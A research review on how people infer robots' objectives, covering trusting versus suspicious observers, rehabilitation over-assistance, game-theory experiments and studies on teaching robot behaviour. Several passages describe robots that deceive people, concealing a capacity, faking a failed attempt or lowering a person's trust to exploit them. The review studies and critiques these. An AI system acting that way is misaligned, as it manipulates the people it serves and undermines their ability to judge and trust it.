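Losey and Sadigh give two reasons for building robots on the trusting model. First, a robot that plans for a trusting person works out when to signal and what signal to send, so the designer doesn't have to list signals or reward the robot for using them. Second, robots can help too much, especially in rehabilitation, where patients recover by making the effort themselves.

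Over-assistance does seem to be a real problem. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* identifies only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. In one, an early walking robot did nothing active to prevent slacking, and in the other, a robot moved the patient's wrist while the patient stayed passive. *Towards functional robotic training* reports a study in which 40 healthy people learned to balance a virtual pendulum with a robotic arm support. Taking the weight of the arm hampered their learning, which the researchers tested afterwards without assistance. Losey and Sadigh instead measured involvement while the robot was acting, which is a less direct sign of benefit.

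The objection is that a robot of this kind gets its results by giving people false beliefs. *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* quotes the philosopher John Danaher's definition of *hidden state deception*, in which a robot uses a signal to conceal a capacity or internal state that it has. The robot that can carry two plates but brings one fits this definition. According to *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), Danaher considers this the most serious kind of robot deception because a robot can use abilities people don't know about to manipulate them.

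It also matters whether the person benefits from the extra work. A stroke patient who works harder may recover better, but the person who fetches extra plates just has more to carry. In *Good Robot Design or Machiavellian?*, Sanoubari, Seo and colleagues (2019) describe a case like the second, in which a robot adapted to the culture of passers-by. The adaptation did little for the people but could bring the robot free labour, and the team asked their colleagues whether this was good design or manipulation.

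If useful signals appear without a special reward, so do misleading ones, and a designer who doesn't want them has to add something to prevent them. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), when the simulated robot's model of the person assumed reverse psychology, the robot began to manipulate the person by lowering their trust to exploit the reaction. This could improve performance in the short term, but people might eventually stop using the robot, so the paper proposed an extra reward for gaining trust. Li and colleagues' planner has an optional penalty for leaving others with a wrong estimate, which would serve a similar purpose.

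Rehabilitation robots can get the same effort from patients without giving them a false belief. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* describes assist-as-needed controllers, which let patients move by themselves and help only when performance drops below an acceptable level. *Evaluation of a novel real-time adaptive assist-as-needed controller* (Arantes, Bressan and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot study of a version that adjusts its help according to electrical signals from the patient's muscles.

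The pendulum study left open why people steered more, and the answer partly determines whether misleading a patient could ever be worthwhile. If people steered more because the pole was falling, a therapist could tell patients that the robot will sometimes make the exercise harder without weakening the effect. If they steered more because they thought the robot didn't care about the pole, telling patients would weaken the effect, and a designer would have to choose between the extra effort and the patient's informed consent.

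## Do people assume that a robot simply pursues its objective?

The trusting model assumes that people think a robot is pursuing an objective, and that they don't suspect it of acting to shape their beliefs. Either could be true of a person without the other. Losey and Sadigh say that people often assume robots are rational, citing the inverse-planning study by Baker and colleagues. Participants in that study watched dots move through mazes and were told that the dots were intelligent aliens, so it shows how people reason about something they already regard as an agent, but not whether they regard a robot as one.

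### Reading a dot's destination

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a small circle move through a room 17 squares wide and nine high. The room had three possible destinations, marked A, B and C, and a wall that was either solid or had a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each destination was. Baker and colleagues collected ratings for 99 clips and compared the averages with the predictions of four models.

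Three of the models use inverse planning. In the first, the dot has one destination and keeps it. In the second, it may change its destination after any step. In the third, it may have one stop to make on the way. The fourth is a simple rule based only on the latest step, in which the inferred destination is the one the dot has just moved towards.

In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged where the dot had been heading at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted which route the dot would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average answers.

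| Model of the dot | Current destination | Earlier destination | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed destination | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Destination may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| May stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the latest-step rule did almost as well as the best planning model because the two make similar predictions on most paths. Their predictions differ when the dot goes around the wall even though a gap leads straight to B. At one point on such a path, the latest step fitted A and B equally well, but people rated A nearly twice as likely because they were still considering the earlier detour.

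Losey and Sadigh's simulations included a person who follows something like the latest-step rule. This person expects the robot's next few pushes to repeat the last one and infers no objective. If the robot pulls the table backwards, they expect more backward pulls and have reason to push harder, just as a trusting person does. But if the robot then started pushing forwards again, the first person would relax immediately, while the trusting person would still think that the robot dislikes effort. An experimenter who recorded only the response to the backward pull couldn't tell whether someone had attributed an objective to the robot.

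The model with one fixed destination had the lowest correlation in all three experiments, though in the second it was not significantly worse than the model with a stop on the way. This result is relevant to the trusting model, which also keeps θᵣ fixed throughout the task. When a robot brings one plate and then two, the trusting person in the model revises their estimate of a constant carrying cost, but a real person may think the robot changed its mind. The comparison is loose because a destination is easier to change than a dislike of carrying.

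The instructions may also have affected how much people learned from a detour. In the first experiment, people heard that each alien was moving toward a goal. The best-fitting β, which measures how reliably an agent picks its best option, was 2.0. In the second, they heard that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go, and the best-fitting β was 0.5. If one move is better than another by one unit, an agent with a β of 2.0 is 7.4 times as likely to choose the better move, compared with 1.6 times for an agent with a β of 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that the wording may have caused the drop, or that judging an earlier moment was harder. If the wording did cause it, a manufacturer's description of a robot could change how much people read into its movements.

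### Could the robot have no objective?

Baker and colleagues suggest extending their model so that the observer also considers whether the moving thing is an agent. The plate example can be extended in the same way by adding a third type of robot, which has no objective and brings one or two plates at random. Suppose the person gives this type a probability of 0.2 and still thinks a robot with an objective is three times as likely to have a low carrying cost as a high one. The likelihoods for the low-cost and high-cost types stay the same.

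| What the robot has brought | Carrying is cheap | Carrying is costly | No objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One plate | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| One, then one | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| One, then two | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| One, two, one, two | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

To this person, a single surprising action is weak evidence that the robot has no objective. Inconsistent behaviour is much stronger evidence, and after four alternating trips they think the robot is probably acting at random. A consistent robot seems purposeful to them even when they dislike what it is doing.

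People often see purposes in very simple movements. Baker and colleagues cite research in which adults had the impression that moving shapes had mental states, even after being told not to interpret them that way. Infants of six to 12 months also expect a moving shape to take an efficient route to its goal. These findings make it plausible that people will also attribute goals to robots, which often look more like agents than simple shapes do.

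In the pendulum study, volunteers tended to say that they understood the objective of the robot that tipped the pole, which is weak evidence that they were willing to credit it with one. But one item asked whether they could tell what the robot "wanted to achieve", and none asked whether it was broken or behaving at random, so volunteers who thought it had malfunctioned could not say so directly.

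### Watching a robot that is still learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a robot learns from rewards which actions work best. It has an objective from the start but hasn't yet learned how to achieve it, so it tries many actions that turn out badly. An observer who assumes that its actions are efficient could therefore conclude that it has a different objective, or none.

In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked people what they inferred from watching such learners. In the first study, nine people talked aloud while watching a character learn to cross a frozen lake. The researchers identified 264 separate statements, of which 23 were about the character's goals, 36 about what it knew, 50 about how it made decisions, and 18 about how it learned. Participants knew that the character was learning a task, so they may have taken its goals for granted and mentioned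 them less often.

Some of the goals people mentioned were not in the reward function. One person thought the character was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although it received no reward for safety. Avoiding holes in the ice helps the character reach the exit, so the observer had mistaken a means for part of the objective. The mistake makes no difference on this lake, but it would matter if the character could reach the exit sooner by taking a risk, because the observer would expect it to avoid the risk.

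In the second study, 34 participants watched clips of two service robots. One had to clean up dirt and leave a room without breaking any vases, and the other had to push a box of medication across a table to a patient. Participants saw three clips of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training. After each clip, they answered questions about the robot's goals, knowledge, decisions and learning. Their 816 answers contained 1,105 separate statements, which the researchers sorted into categories.

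One category was a lack of goals. For example, one participant was not sure the robot had "any idea of a goal in mind". Others said the robot lacked knowledge, was not making decisions or was not learning. As the robots improved, statements that they lacked knowledge became rarer and had almost disappeared by the last clips. Ratings of the robots' progress roughly followed their actual performance.

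The study encouraged people to see goals. Everyone read a description of each robot's objective and rewards before watching it, and one question asked what goals they thought the robot had. The many goals people named are therefore weak evidence that observers attribute goals without prompting. The denials are revealing because people who replied that the robot seemed to have no goal were rejecting the premise of the question.

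These people had just read about the robot's reward function, so they may have meant that the robot had not yet worked out what to aim for, rather than that it had no reward function. That is a reasonable description of early training. The trusting model excludes this possibility because it assumes that every type of robot already knows its best plan, so the person can explain poor performance only by choosing a different θᵣ.

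### Won't, can't or hasn't learned to

A robot may bring only one plate because its objective penalizes carrying, because its gripper can't hold two, or because it hasn't yet learned that carrying two would earn more reward. Losey and Sadigh don't consistently distinguish between the first two explanations. In their introduction, the person infers that the robot assigns a high cost to carrying several plates, but later in the same example the person infers that the robot can't carry more. Their reward function has only one parameter for the robot, the cost of carrying, so it can represent either explanation only as a high cost.

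This may be good enough for predicting what happens at one dinner, since a person who wants the table set will probably help in either case. The explanations lead to different predictions when the value of the plates changes. Suppose each plate is worth v instead of the one unit of reward it is worth in the original game. A robot that works alone and can carry two plates then prefers carrying two to carrying one when v is greater than 3θᵣ, and prefers carrying one to carrying none when v is greater than θᵣ. The table compares an unwilling robot with θᵣ = 0.5 to two robots with θᵣ = 0.2, one that can't carry two plates and one that is still learning.

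| Why it brought one plate | Plate worth 0.4 | Plate worth 1 | Plate worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It dislikes carrying | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| It can't carry two | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It is still learning | 1 eventually | 2 eventually | 2 eventually |

A person who thinks that the robot can't carry two plates will see no point in asking it to try harder when important guests are coming. But if the robot was only unwilling, and its reward reflects the importance of the dinner, it would have brought two. A person who thinks that the robot is unwilling when it is actually unable wastes effort by increasing the reward, because its gripper still can't hold two plates. If the robot is still learning, more practice may help more than a larger reward or a new gripper.

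Movements can carry information that a count of plates leaves out. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed motions for robots that can't complete a task. The robot imitates a successful robot's motion as closely as its physical limits allow, so that an observer can see both what it is trying to do and why it fails. In their user study, these motions helped people understand both and made them more willing to work with the robot again.

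Inverse planning explains why a failed attempt is informative. An unwilling robot has little reason to spend effort on an attempt that achieves nothing. Suppose a robot that can't lift a second plate visibly tries to lift it eight times in ten, and an unwilling robot visibly tries once in ten. If a person initially thinks the robot is equally likely to be incapable or unwilling, seeing a failed attempt raises the probability that it is incapable from 0.5 to 0.89.

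But an unwilling robot could fake the attempt to get help. If the person thinks that unwilling robots do this half the time, the attempt raises the probability that the robot is incapable to only 0.62. A motion that helps a trusting person tell "can't" from "won't" can therefore also mislead them. How much people can learn from the motion depends on the trusting model's second assumption, that the robot isn't acting for an audience.

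### How much difference does a little suspicion make?

Suspicion can be a matter of degree. The suspicious person in the earlier example was certain that a robot with a low carrying cost would hold plates back to get help. Suppose someone instead gives this a probability of q. A robot that holds back brings one plate nine times in ten, instead of one time in ten. With the original prior of 0.25 for a high cost, the person's belief after seeing one plate is

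P(costly | one plate) = 0.225 / (0.3 + 0.6q)

This is 0.75 when q is zero, as in the trusting model, but falls to 0.5 when q is only 0.25. A person who only suspects that robots are manipulative therefore learns much less from a single plate than one who trusts them.

Doubting that the robot has an objective can reduce the person's belief by about as much. The table compares three people who have all seen the robot bring one plate. The second is the person who gave a probability of 0.2 to a random robot, and the third sets q to 0.25. The last column assumes that a robot that holds back will hold back again on the next trip.

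| Person | Probability that carrying is costly | Probability of one plate next time |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Doubts that it has an objective | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Suspects that it holds back | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If asked only about the robot's carrying cost, the last two people would give nearly the same answer. Their predictions for the next trip differ more, because the suspicious person expects a manipulative robot to act consistently, while the other thinks the robot might be acting randomly. An experiment on trust should therefore ask people what they expect the robot to do as well as what they think its objective is.

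### Anticipating an opponent's next move

The best-known evidence on whether people think this way comes from games between people. Losey and Sadigh cite Hedden and Zhang (2002), *What do you think I think you think?*, to support their claim that real people are not completely rational. In that study, college-age adults played a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The game can end at any of several stages, each with its own payoffs for the two players. Participants predicted the other player's move and then chose their own.

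The payoffs below are invented to show how such a game works. The game starts at A, where the participant decides whether to stop or go on to B. At B, the opponent decides whether to stop or go on to C. At C, the participant decides whether to stop or go on to D.

| Where the game ends | Participant's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 1 |

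A short-sighted opponent at B sees that C is worth more to them than B and moves there. The participant then moves to D and earns 4. An opponent who looks further ahead realizes that the participant would move from C to D, so they stop at B and the participant earns only 1. The participant should therefore leave A if the opponent is short-sighted but stay at A if the opponent plans ahead.

Hedden and Zhang found that participants initially tended to assume the opponent didn't anticipate the participant's next move. Participants revised this assumption as they saw more of the opponent's choices. They generally chose moves consistent with their predictions, so they had more difficulty predicting the opponent than acting on the prediction.

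This is evidence against both the rational model and the trusting model. A trusting person expects the robot to anticipate their moves, and overlooks only that it may plan around their belief about its objective. In Hedden and Zhang's game, both players know all the payoffs, so neither has a hidden objective. A trusting person would therefore play it the same way as a rational person, and someone who treats the opponent as short-sighted is less strategic than either.

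Goodie, Doshi and Young (2012), in *Levels of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Competitive Games*, found that people reasoned more deeply when such games were simpler and more competitive. The study used *fixed-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Participants tended from the start to expect their opponent to look ahead. They often expected this even of short-sighted opponents and made worse choices as a result. In the invented game above, the same mistake would make someone stop at A for 3 when they could have had 4.

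A fixed-sum game makes the conflict obvious and gives players fewer numbers to keep in mind, because each player's payoff determines the other's. Either change could cause the deeper reasoning. If the conflict causes it, people should be more suspicious of a robot that competes with them, but if the simplicity does, they might reason just as deeply about a cooperative robot in an equally simple task. Goodie and colleagues also found that replacing an abstract version of the game with a realistic cover story made no difference to the depth of reasoning, so making a task feel familiar may not be enough to change how people think about it.

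### Believing someone with a reason to exaggerate

*Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) comes closer to testing suspicion, because one player in the experiment has private information. As in the model of Kartik and colleagues, the sender knows a number, sends the receiver a message about it, and wants the receiver to act as if the number were higher. Both players know how much higher, so the receiver knows exactly why the sender would exaggerate.

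Receivers relied on the messages more than equilibrium theory predicts, but the messages were also more informative than predicted. The receivers' extra trust could therefore be a sensible response to more honest senders, rather than the credulity that economists have modelled. Suppose half the senders tell the truth and half report a number two units too high. A receiver who subtracts one unit is right on average, while one who assumes that everyone exaggerates by two units is too suspicious.

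Cai and Wang also found that messages conveyed less information when the two players' interests were further apart, as the theory predicts, though the effect was smaller than it would be in equilibrium. This suggests that people may discount a robot's actions if they can see a motive for misleading them, but may not discount them enough.

The comparison with robots has limits. The sender lost nothing directly by sending a false message, whereas a robot that brings one plate gives up some reward to create a false impression. The receivers also knew the sender's motive from the rules, but a person at the dinner table would first have to consider that the robot might gain from being helped.

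### Do these results apply to robots?

One recent experiment suggests that people expect different behavior from a machine than from another person. In *Humans Expect Rationality and Cooperation from LLM Opponents in Strategic Games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had people play a number-guessing game for money, both against other people and against large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Everyone picks a number, and the player closest to a set fraction of the average wins. Players who expect others to reason further ahead should choose lower numbers, and in equilibrium everyone chooses zero.

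People chose lower numbers against the language models, mainly because more of them chose zero. The change came mostly from people who were good at strategic reasoning. Those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to be willing to cooperate. Expecting an AI system to be clever but not necessarily hostile fits the trusting model reasonably well. However, the guessing game has no hidden objective, so it doesn't show whether these players would have suspected the system of misleading them.

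Someone's strategic reasoning in one game may also be a poor predictor of what they will do in another. Georganas, Healy and Weber, in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, found that people reasoned to fairly consistent depths within one family of similar games. In a second family, a person's depth in one game was virtually no help in predicting their depth in another, and even the ranking of people changed. Direct measures of strategic intelligence generally did not predict depth either. A robot company therefore could not safely use a short puzzle to classify its customers as trusting or suspicious in the kitchen.

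Practice may transfer poorly too. According to Crawford and colleagues, people with enough experience of similar games tend to learn to play the equilibrium. In a situation with few precedents, they would have to work it out by thinking, which is often too complicated to be plausible. Their everyday example is the signs on trucks that warn other drivers that if they can't see the truck's mirrors, the trucker can't see them. People apparently need a reminder even for this simple step of taking another person's view.

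Someone with a new household robot has little experience to go on, and the robot may give them little chance to learn. In Hedden and Zhang's game, the opponent's choice soon shows whether a prediction was right. In the plate game, a person who takes over after one plate doesn't discover their mistake, because the robot then brings nothing, as they expected of a robot that dislikes carrying. They would learn more if they stayed seated and the robot expected no help, since a robot with a cost of 0.2 would then bring two plates. If the robot still expected help, it might bring nothing, and they would have fewer plates and no new information.

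### Where suspicion is most likely

None of the experiments described here used the plate task, or anything close to it, to test whether people think the robot is holding back. The existing results are enough to judge which settings favour trust, but not to estimate how many people are trusting.

People seem most likely to trust a robot when they are meeting it for the first time, its goal appears to match theirs, and its actions have an obvious explanation. Rehabilitation often fits this description. A patient has little reason to think that a robot is making an exercise harder in order to influence what they believe, especially if they assume that it might be faulty or badly adjusted. However, a patient who blames a fault doesn't fit the trusting model either, even though they aren't suspicious.

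Suspicion seems more likely when the conflict is obvious and the choice is simple, as when two cars want the same gap in traffic. A driver who sees an automated car edge forward can easily imagine that it is testing whether they will give way, and they find out within seconds whether it was prepared to stop. This resembles the fixed-sum games in which people looked furthest ahead, so drivers may be too suspicious and treat a car that is simply trying to merge as if it were bluffing.

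The dinner table falls between these cases. The person and the robot both want the plates on the table, but each would prefer the other to carry them. A person who notices only the shared aim will probably take the single plate as a sign that carrying is costly for the robot. Learning that the robot saves its battery when people help could be enough to suggest a motive for holding back. With the numbers used here, if this makes the person think there is more than a one-in-four chance that a robot with a low carrying cost would hold back, one plate is no longer enough to convince them that carrying is probably costly for it.

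## How accurately do people update when they watch a robot act?

A person who believes a robot has an objective, and doesn't suspect it of holding back, can still misjudge what its behaviour reveals. They have to judge how well a movement fits each possible objective, then use that judgement to predict what the robot will do in new situations. Most experiments test both abilities at once by showing people examples of a robot's behaviour and asking what it will do next.

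### Exact and approximate inference

Huang and colleagues begin with the strict learner described earlier, who never misjudges the fit. If ξ (xi) is the trajectory the person sees, the exact likelihood is

P(ξ | θ) = 1 if no other trajectory earns more than ξ under θ, and 0 otherwise

The approximate models use a distance d between ξ and the best trajectory under θ. The person may rule out θ only when d exceeds a tolerance τ (tau), or may treat θ as less likely the larger d is:

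All-or-nothing: P(ξ | θ) ∝ 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

Graded: P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(−λ × d)

The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily a mismatch counts against θ.

Huang and colleagues measure d in three ways. The reward-based distance is how much less reward ξ earns than the best trajectory under θ, which suits a person who can't tell nearly equal total rewards apart. The position-based distance is the average distance between the two trajectories over time, which suits a person who confuses paths that look alike. The strategy-based distance is zero if both trajectories follow the same general strategy, such as merging behind another car, and infinite otherwise. Because it is always zero or infinite, it gives the same result whether elimination is all-or-nothing or graded, so the three distances produce five distinct approximate models instead of six.

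Suppose a passenger sees a car merge behind another one and considers three objectives. Under the true objective, the observed path is the best. Under a slightly less cautious objective, the best path also merges behind but runs a metre closer, and the observed path earns 0.7 units less than that path. Under the third objective, the best path merges ahead and is 12 metres from the observed path on average, but it earns only 0.1 units more. The table gives the likelihood of the observed path under each objective, with λ = 1 and tolerances of 0.5 units and 2 metres.

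| How the person updates | True objective | Slightly less cautious | Almost indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing, by reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Graded, by reward | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| All-or-nothing, by position | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Graded, by position | 1 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| By strategy | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After watching the same manoeuvre, a person who compares rewards still thinks the car might merge ahead next time, while a person who compares positions has ruled this out.

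### The link to maximum-entropy learning

The graded reward-based model is mathematically the same as *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, a standard method for inferring an objective from imperfect demonstrations. In that method, a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward R:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(λ × R(ξ, θ))

Let ξ* be the best trajectory under θ. Once θ is fixed, R(ξ*, θ) is the same number whichever trajectory the person sees, so dividing by exp(λ × R(ξ*, θ)) doesn't change the relative probabilities of the trajectories:

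exp(λ × R(ξ, θ)) / exp(λ × R(ξ*, θ)) = exp(−λ × [R(ξ*, θ) − R(ξ, θ)]) = exp(−λ × d)

This is why the two imperfect learners described earlier, one who doubts the robot's precision and one who can't judge rewards precisely, update by the same formula.

The equivalence holds only if each θ's probabilities are rescaled to add up to one across all trajectories. Huang and colleagues skipped the rescaling in their experiments because it made little difference to their results, but it can matter elsewhere. Suppose one robot gets 2.2 more units of reward for bringing one plate than for bringing two, and another gets the same reward either way. Bringing one plate is optimal for both, so without rescaling both likelihoods are 1, and a person who starts at 50–50 stays there after seeing the robot do this. With λ = 1 and only these two actions, rescaling gives likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.5, and the probability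 of the first robot rises to 0.64.

### Teaching people how a car drives

To compare the models, Huang and colleagues used each one to choose examples for teaching people how a simulated car drives. They generated 21,216 motorway situations, each with three lanes and one other vehicle. In the informative ones, the car had to merge ahead of or behind the other vehicle, follow or overtake a vehicle in front, or speed up or move aside for one close behind.

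For each model, a program picked the situation that most increased the simulated learner's probability for the true θ, then added others the same way, up to a limit of ten. The exact model needed only one example, because in that situation every other candidate θ would have produced a slightly different trajectory. To learn as much from that example, a real passenger would have to notice all of those differences.

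Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who could correctly state the car's two possible goals. Each person saw the examples chosen by one model, then six new situations with four possible trajectories in each. For each situation, they picked the trajectory that best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The *confidence score* is this rating if the answer is right and minus the rating if it is wrong, so a confident mistake lowers the score more than a hesitant one.

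The best approximate model measured distance by position and used all-or-nothing elimination. In follow-up studies, Huang and colleagues compared it with eight randomly chosen situations, then added examples so that people saw every strategy the car could use.

| Comparison of confidence scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance by position, strategy or reward | Position best, reward worst (p = .07) |
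| Best approximate model against exact inference | Approximate better (p = .025) |
| Best approximate model against random examples | No significant difference (p = .23) |
| Best approximate model with every strategy shown, against random examples | Approximate better (p = .049) |
| Random examples with every strategy shown, against random examples | No significant difference (p = .159) |

Most of the approximate models did little better than exact inference. All-or-nothing and graded elimination did about equally well, and showing more examples did not improve scores (r = 0.03).

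The p-value for the best model is too low, because Huang and colleagues chose that model using the same scores they then compared with exact inference. The best of five models will often look good partly by luck. A standard correction multiplies the p-value by five, which gives about .13. The p-value of .049 is also uncorrected, and it comes from comparing new participants with a random group recruited earlier.

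The evidence for showing every strategy also includes statistics that don't match. Huang and colleagues report a marginal overall benefit (F(1, 107) = 1.82, p = .07), but an F of 1.82 corresponds to a p of about .18. A t value of 1.82 would give .07, so one of the published figures is probably a mistake.

The study also tests how people update only indirectly, because it measured how well they could predict the car after a whole set of examples. People can learn well from a set for reasons unrelated to the model used to choose it. Huang and colleagues chose values for τ and λ so that a simulated learner would benefit from several examples, without fitting them to people's answers. A model may therefore have done badly because its tolerance was wrong rather than because people don't reason that way.

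### Expecting the same strategy every time

People generally predicted a strategy well if they had seen an example of it. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than people who had seen neither. For instance, people who had only watched the car merge ahead of other vehicles tended to expect it to always merge ahead.

Huang and colleagues used this pattern to define a count of "helpful" examples. Two examples of merging ahead and none of merging behind count as 2 for a test where the car should merge ahead, and as −2 for one where it should merge behind. This count had a correlation of 0.83 with the groups' average scores on the test situations. They devised the count after seeing the pattern, so confirming the correlation would require a fresh sample.

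None of the tested models explains such a large error. In Huang and colleagues' calculations, an example can never lower the probability of the true θ, because the car's behaviour always fits it perfectly. But a learner's prediction for one situation can get slightly worse. Suppose a car merges ahead whenever the gap is at least a certain length, and never otherwise. A passenger thinks 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres are equally likely, and the true length is 20. The passenger sees the car merge ahead into a gap of 35 metres, which rules out 40. The passenger's probability that the car would merge ahead into a 15-metre gap then rises from 1/4 to 1/3, although the car would not do so.

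| | Before the example | After the example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true value, 20 metres | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Probability that the car merges behind at a gap of 15 metres | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The exact learner becomes a little less sure that the car will merge behind at 15 metres, but still expects it to. A passenger who concludes that this car merges ahead would be wrong.

Huang and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may copy the behaviour without inferring an objective, or use features that the model leaves out. They may also predict the strategy first and then the exact trajectory, in which case they need to see an example of each strategy.

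Alternatively, people may have assumed that someone had chosen the examples to be representative. Suppose a passenger initially thinks the car has a 50% chance of always merging ahead and a 50% chance of sometimes merging behind. The passenger also expects that, if the car uses both strategies, a good teacher will show both with probability 0.9. Seeing only merges ahead then raises the probability that the car always merges ahead from 0.5 to 0.91. This would be sound reasoning from a false premise, because the program chose examples to distinguish values of θ and had no rule about showing every strategy. Researchers could test this explanation by telling half the participants that a computer had drawn the examples at random.

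*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) offers some evidence against copying as the usual explanation. Narayan asked 25 people to explain their predictions about robots moving on a grid. Fifteen mostly discussed the rewards and penalties attached to features and the trade-offs between them, while only two mostly referred back to earlier examples. Seven mainly restated the task or said how confident or confused they were, and one gave answers that fitted no category. The people who reasoned about trade-offs also tended to predict better, though this may be because more attentive people do both.

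The grid shows each feature as a coloured shape, which may encourage people to think in terms of costs. A passenger watching a car has to work out which features matter and how much. The explanations also show only what people were trying to do, and someone who reasons about the cost of mud can still get that cost wrong.

### When an event teaches only one thing

A robot's designer can make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much people will learn from one event. The robot in the experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues helped people clear a table and had two limitations they didn't know about. It could knock a bin off the table when it reached for the nearer bottle, and it couldn't lift the farther bottle when that bottle was full of water.

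One version of the robot planned as if people who saw either limitation would learn about both. It took the nearer bottle in the first round and went for both bottles in the second, assuming its partner would have emptied the farther one by then. When the robot couldn't directly observe what people had learned, six out of ten people left the farther bottle full. Two of the four who emptied it said only that they had had time to do so.

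The people who left the bottle full reasoned sensibly, because knocking over a bin is no evidence of how much a robot can lift. The robot had the wrong model of what they would learn. A better version assumed that people learn only about the action they have just seen, and teams using it scored 42% higher. Even this version slightly overestimated learning. It predicted a 90% chance that people would learn the right response after seeing the robot fail, but only 73% did in the round that Nikolaidis and colleagues checked. These figures concern learning about a robot's abilities, and people may learn about its objective differently.

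### How expectations change what an example teaches

People who see the same example may learn different things from it because they expected different behaviour. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people compare what a robot does with what they thought it would do. If the robot's path was the best one available, it must earn at least as much as the path the person expected:

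w · (features of the robot's path − features of the expected path) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of reward weights, which corresponds to θ. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding the results.

In one example, a delivery robot loses 1 unit for each step and 3 for crossing mud. People know that steps and mud matter, but not how much. The robot first takes two extra steps to avoid some mud. A person who expected it to go straight through learns that crossing mud is at least as bad as taking two steps. In the next example, avoiding the mud would take four extra steps, so the robot crosses it. A person who now expects it to avoid mud however many steps that takes learns that crossing mud is no worse than taking four steps.

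Suppose someone else guesses after the first example that mud costs 2.5, so they correctly expect the robot to cross the mud in the second. An ideal learner would use the crossing to rule out costs above 4, but a person who compares the robot's path only with the one they expected learns nothing. The gradient rule in Losey and Sadigh's simulations also leaves the person's guess unchanged when the robot does what they expected.

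Earlier methods for choosing examples compared the robot's path with paths that differ by one action. These include routes that few people would consider, such as one that avoids a patch of mud and later goes through it. The new method samples the objectives a person might have in mind, computes what each would lead them to expect, and picks the example that rules out the most objectives.

Lee and colleagues tested this with 216 participants, four of whom they excluded as outliers. Participants learned about robots in three simulated tasks and then predicted the robots' paths in new situations. Participants could rewatch the examples before the tests, so memory mattered less than for the forgetful learners that Sagheb and colleagues simulated.

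| Test difficulty | Earlier method | Chosen against expectations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% correct | 83% correct | .002 |
| Hard | 37% correct | 44% correct | .048 |

Overall, the two methods did equally well (p = .49), and people found the new examples more mentally demanding. The loss on easy tests came from people who had to learn about all the features from the start. They got 75% right, while people who saw similarly surprising examples with the features introduced gradually got 91% right.

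These differences are evidence against exact inference. By the standard calculation, every set of examples left the same uncertainty about the weights, so an exact learner should have done about equally well with any of them. What people learned apparently depended on the order of the examples and how surprising each one was. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few examples may have differed too much from what people expected.

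Lee, in *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations*, attributes such departures from the ideal partly to people's limited capacity for calculation. But their mistakes are also partly systematic. Narayan examined wrong answers from earlier research with these tasks and found that on some tests, most people who were wrong had chosen the same path. On another, two wrong paths accounted for most of the errors, and both would make sense if the penalty for mud were smaller than the penalty for two steps. A model that adds the same random noise to every prediction would miss this shared misconception.

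### Checking what people have learned

A robot can rely less on a model of how people learn if it tests them during teaching. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) describes a teaching program that keeps many weighted guesses about what the person believes, a technique called a *particle filter*. After each example, the program lowers the weights of guesses that don't fit it, lowering them more for worse fits. After each wrong answer, it shifts weight towards guesses that would explain the mistake.

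Exact inference can't account for such mistakes. If a person has seen that the penalty for mud is at least two steps and then answers as if there were no penalty, the exact model has already ruled out the belief they seem to hold. Huang and colleagues' graded models would not rule it out, but they only reweight a fixed list of candidates. The particle filter can add new candidates close to the ones that currently look most plausible.

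Lee and colleagues compared three ways of teaching, with 68 people in each group after exclusions. One group saw only examples, a second also took tests and saw the correct answers, and a third also received further examples and tests after mistakes. They scored people's later predictions by *regret*, the reward lost by following the predicted path instead of the best one.

| Teaching method | Average regret |
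|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.42 |
| Examples, tests and correct answers | 0.29 |
| Full program with extra help after mistakes | 0.24 |

Regret was 43% lower with the full program than with examples alone (p = .027), although the groups had the same median number of examples and tests. The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two tasks.

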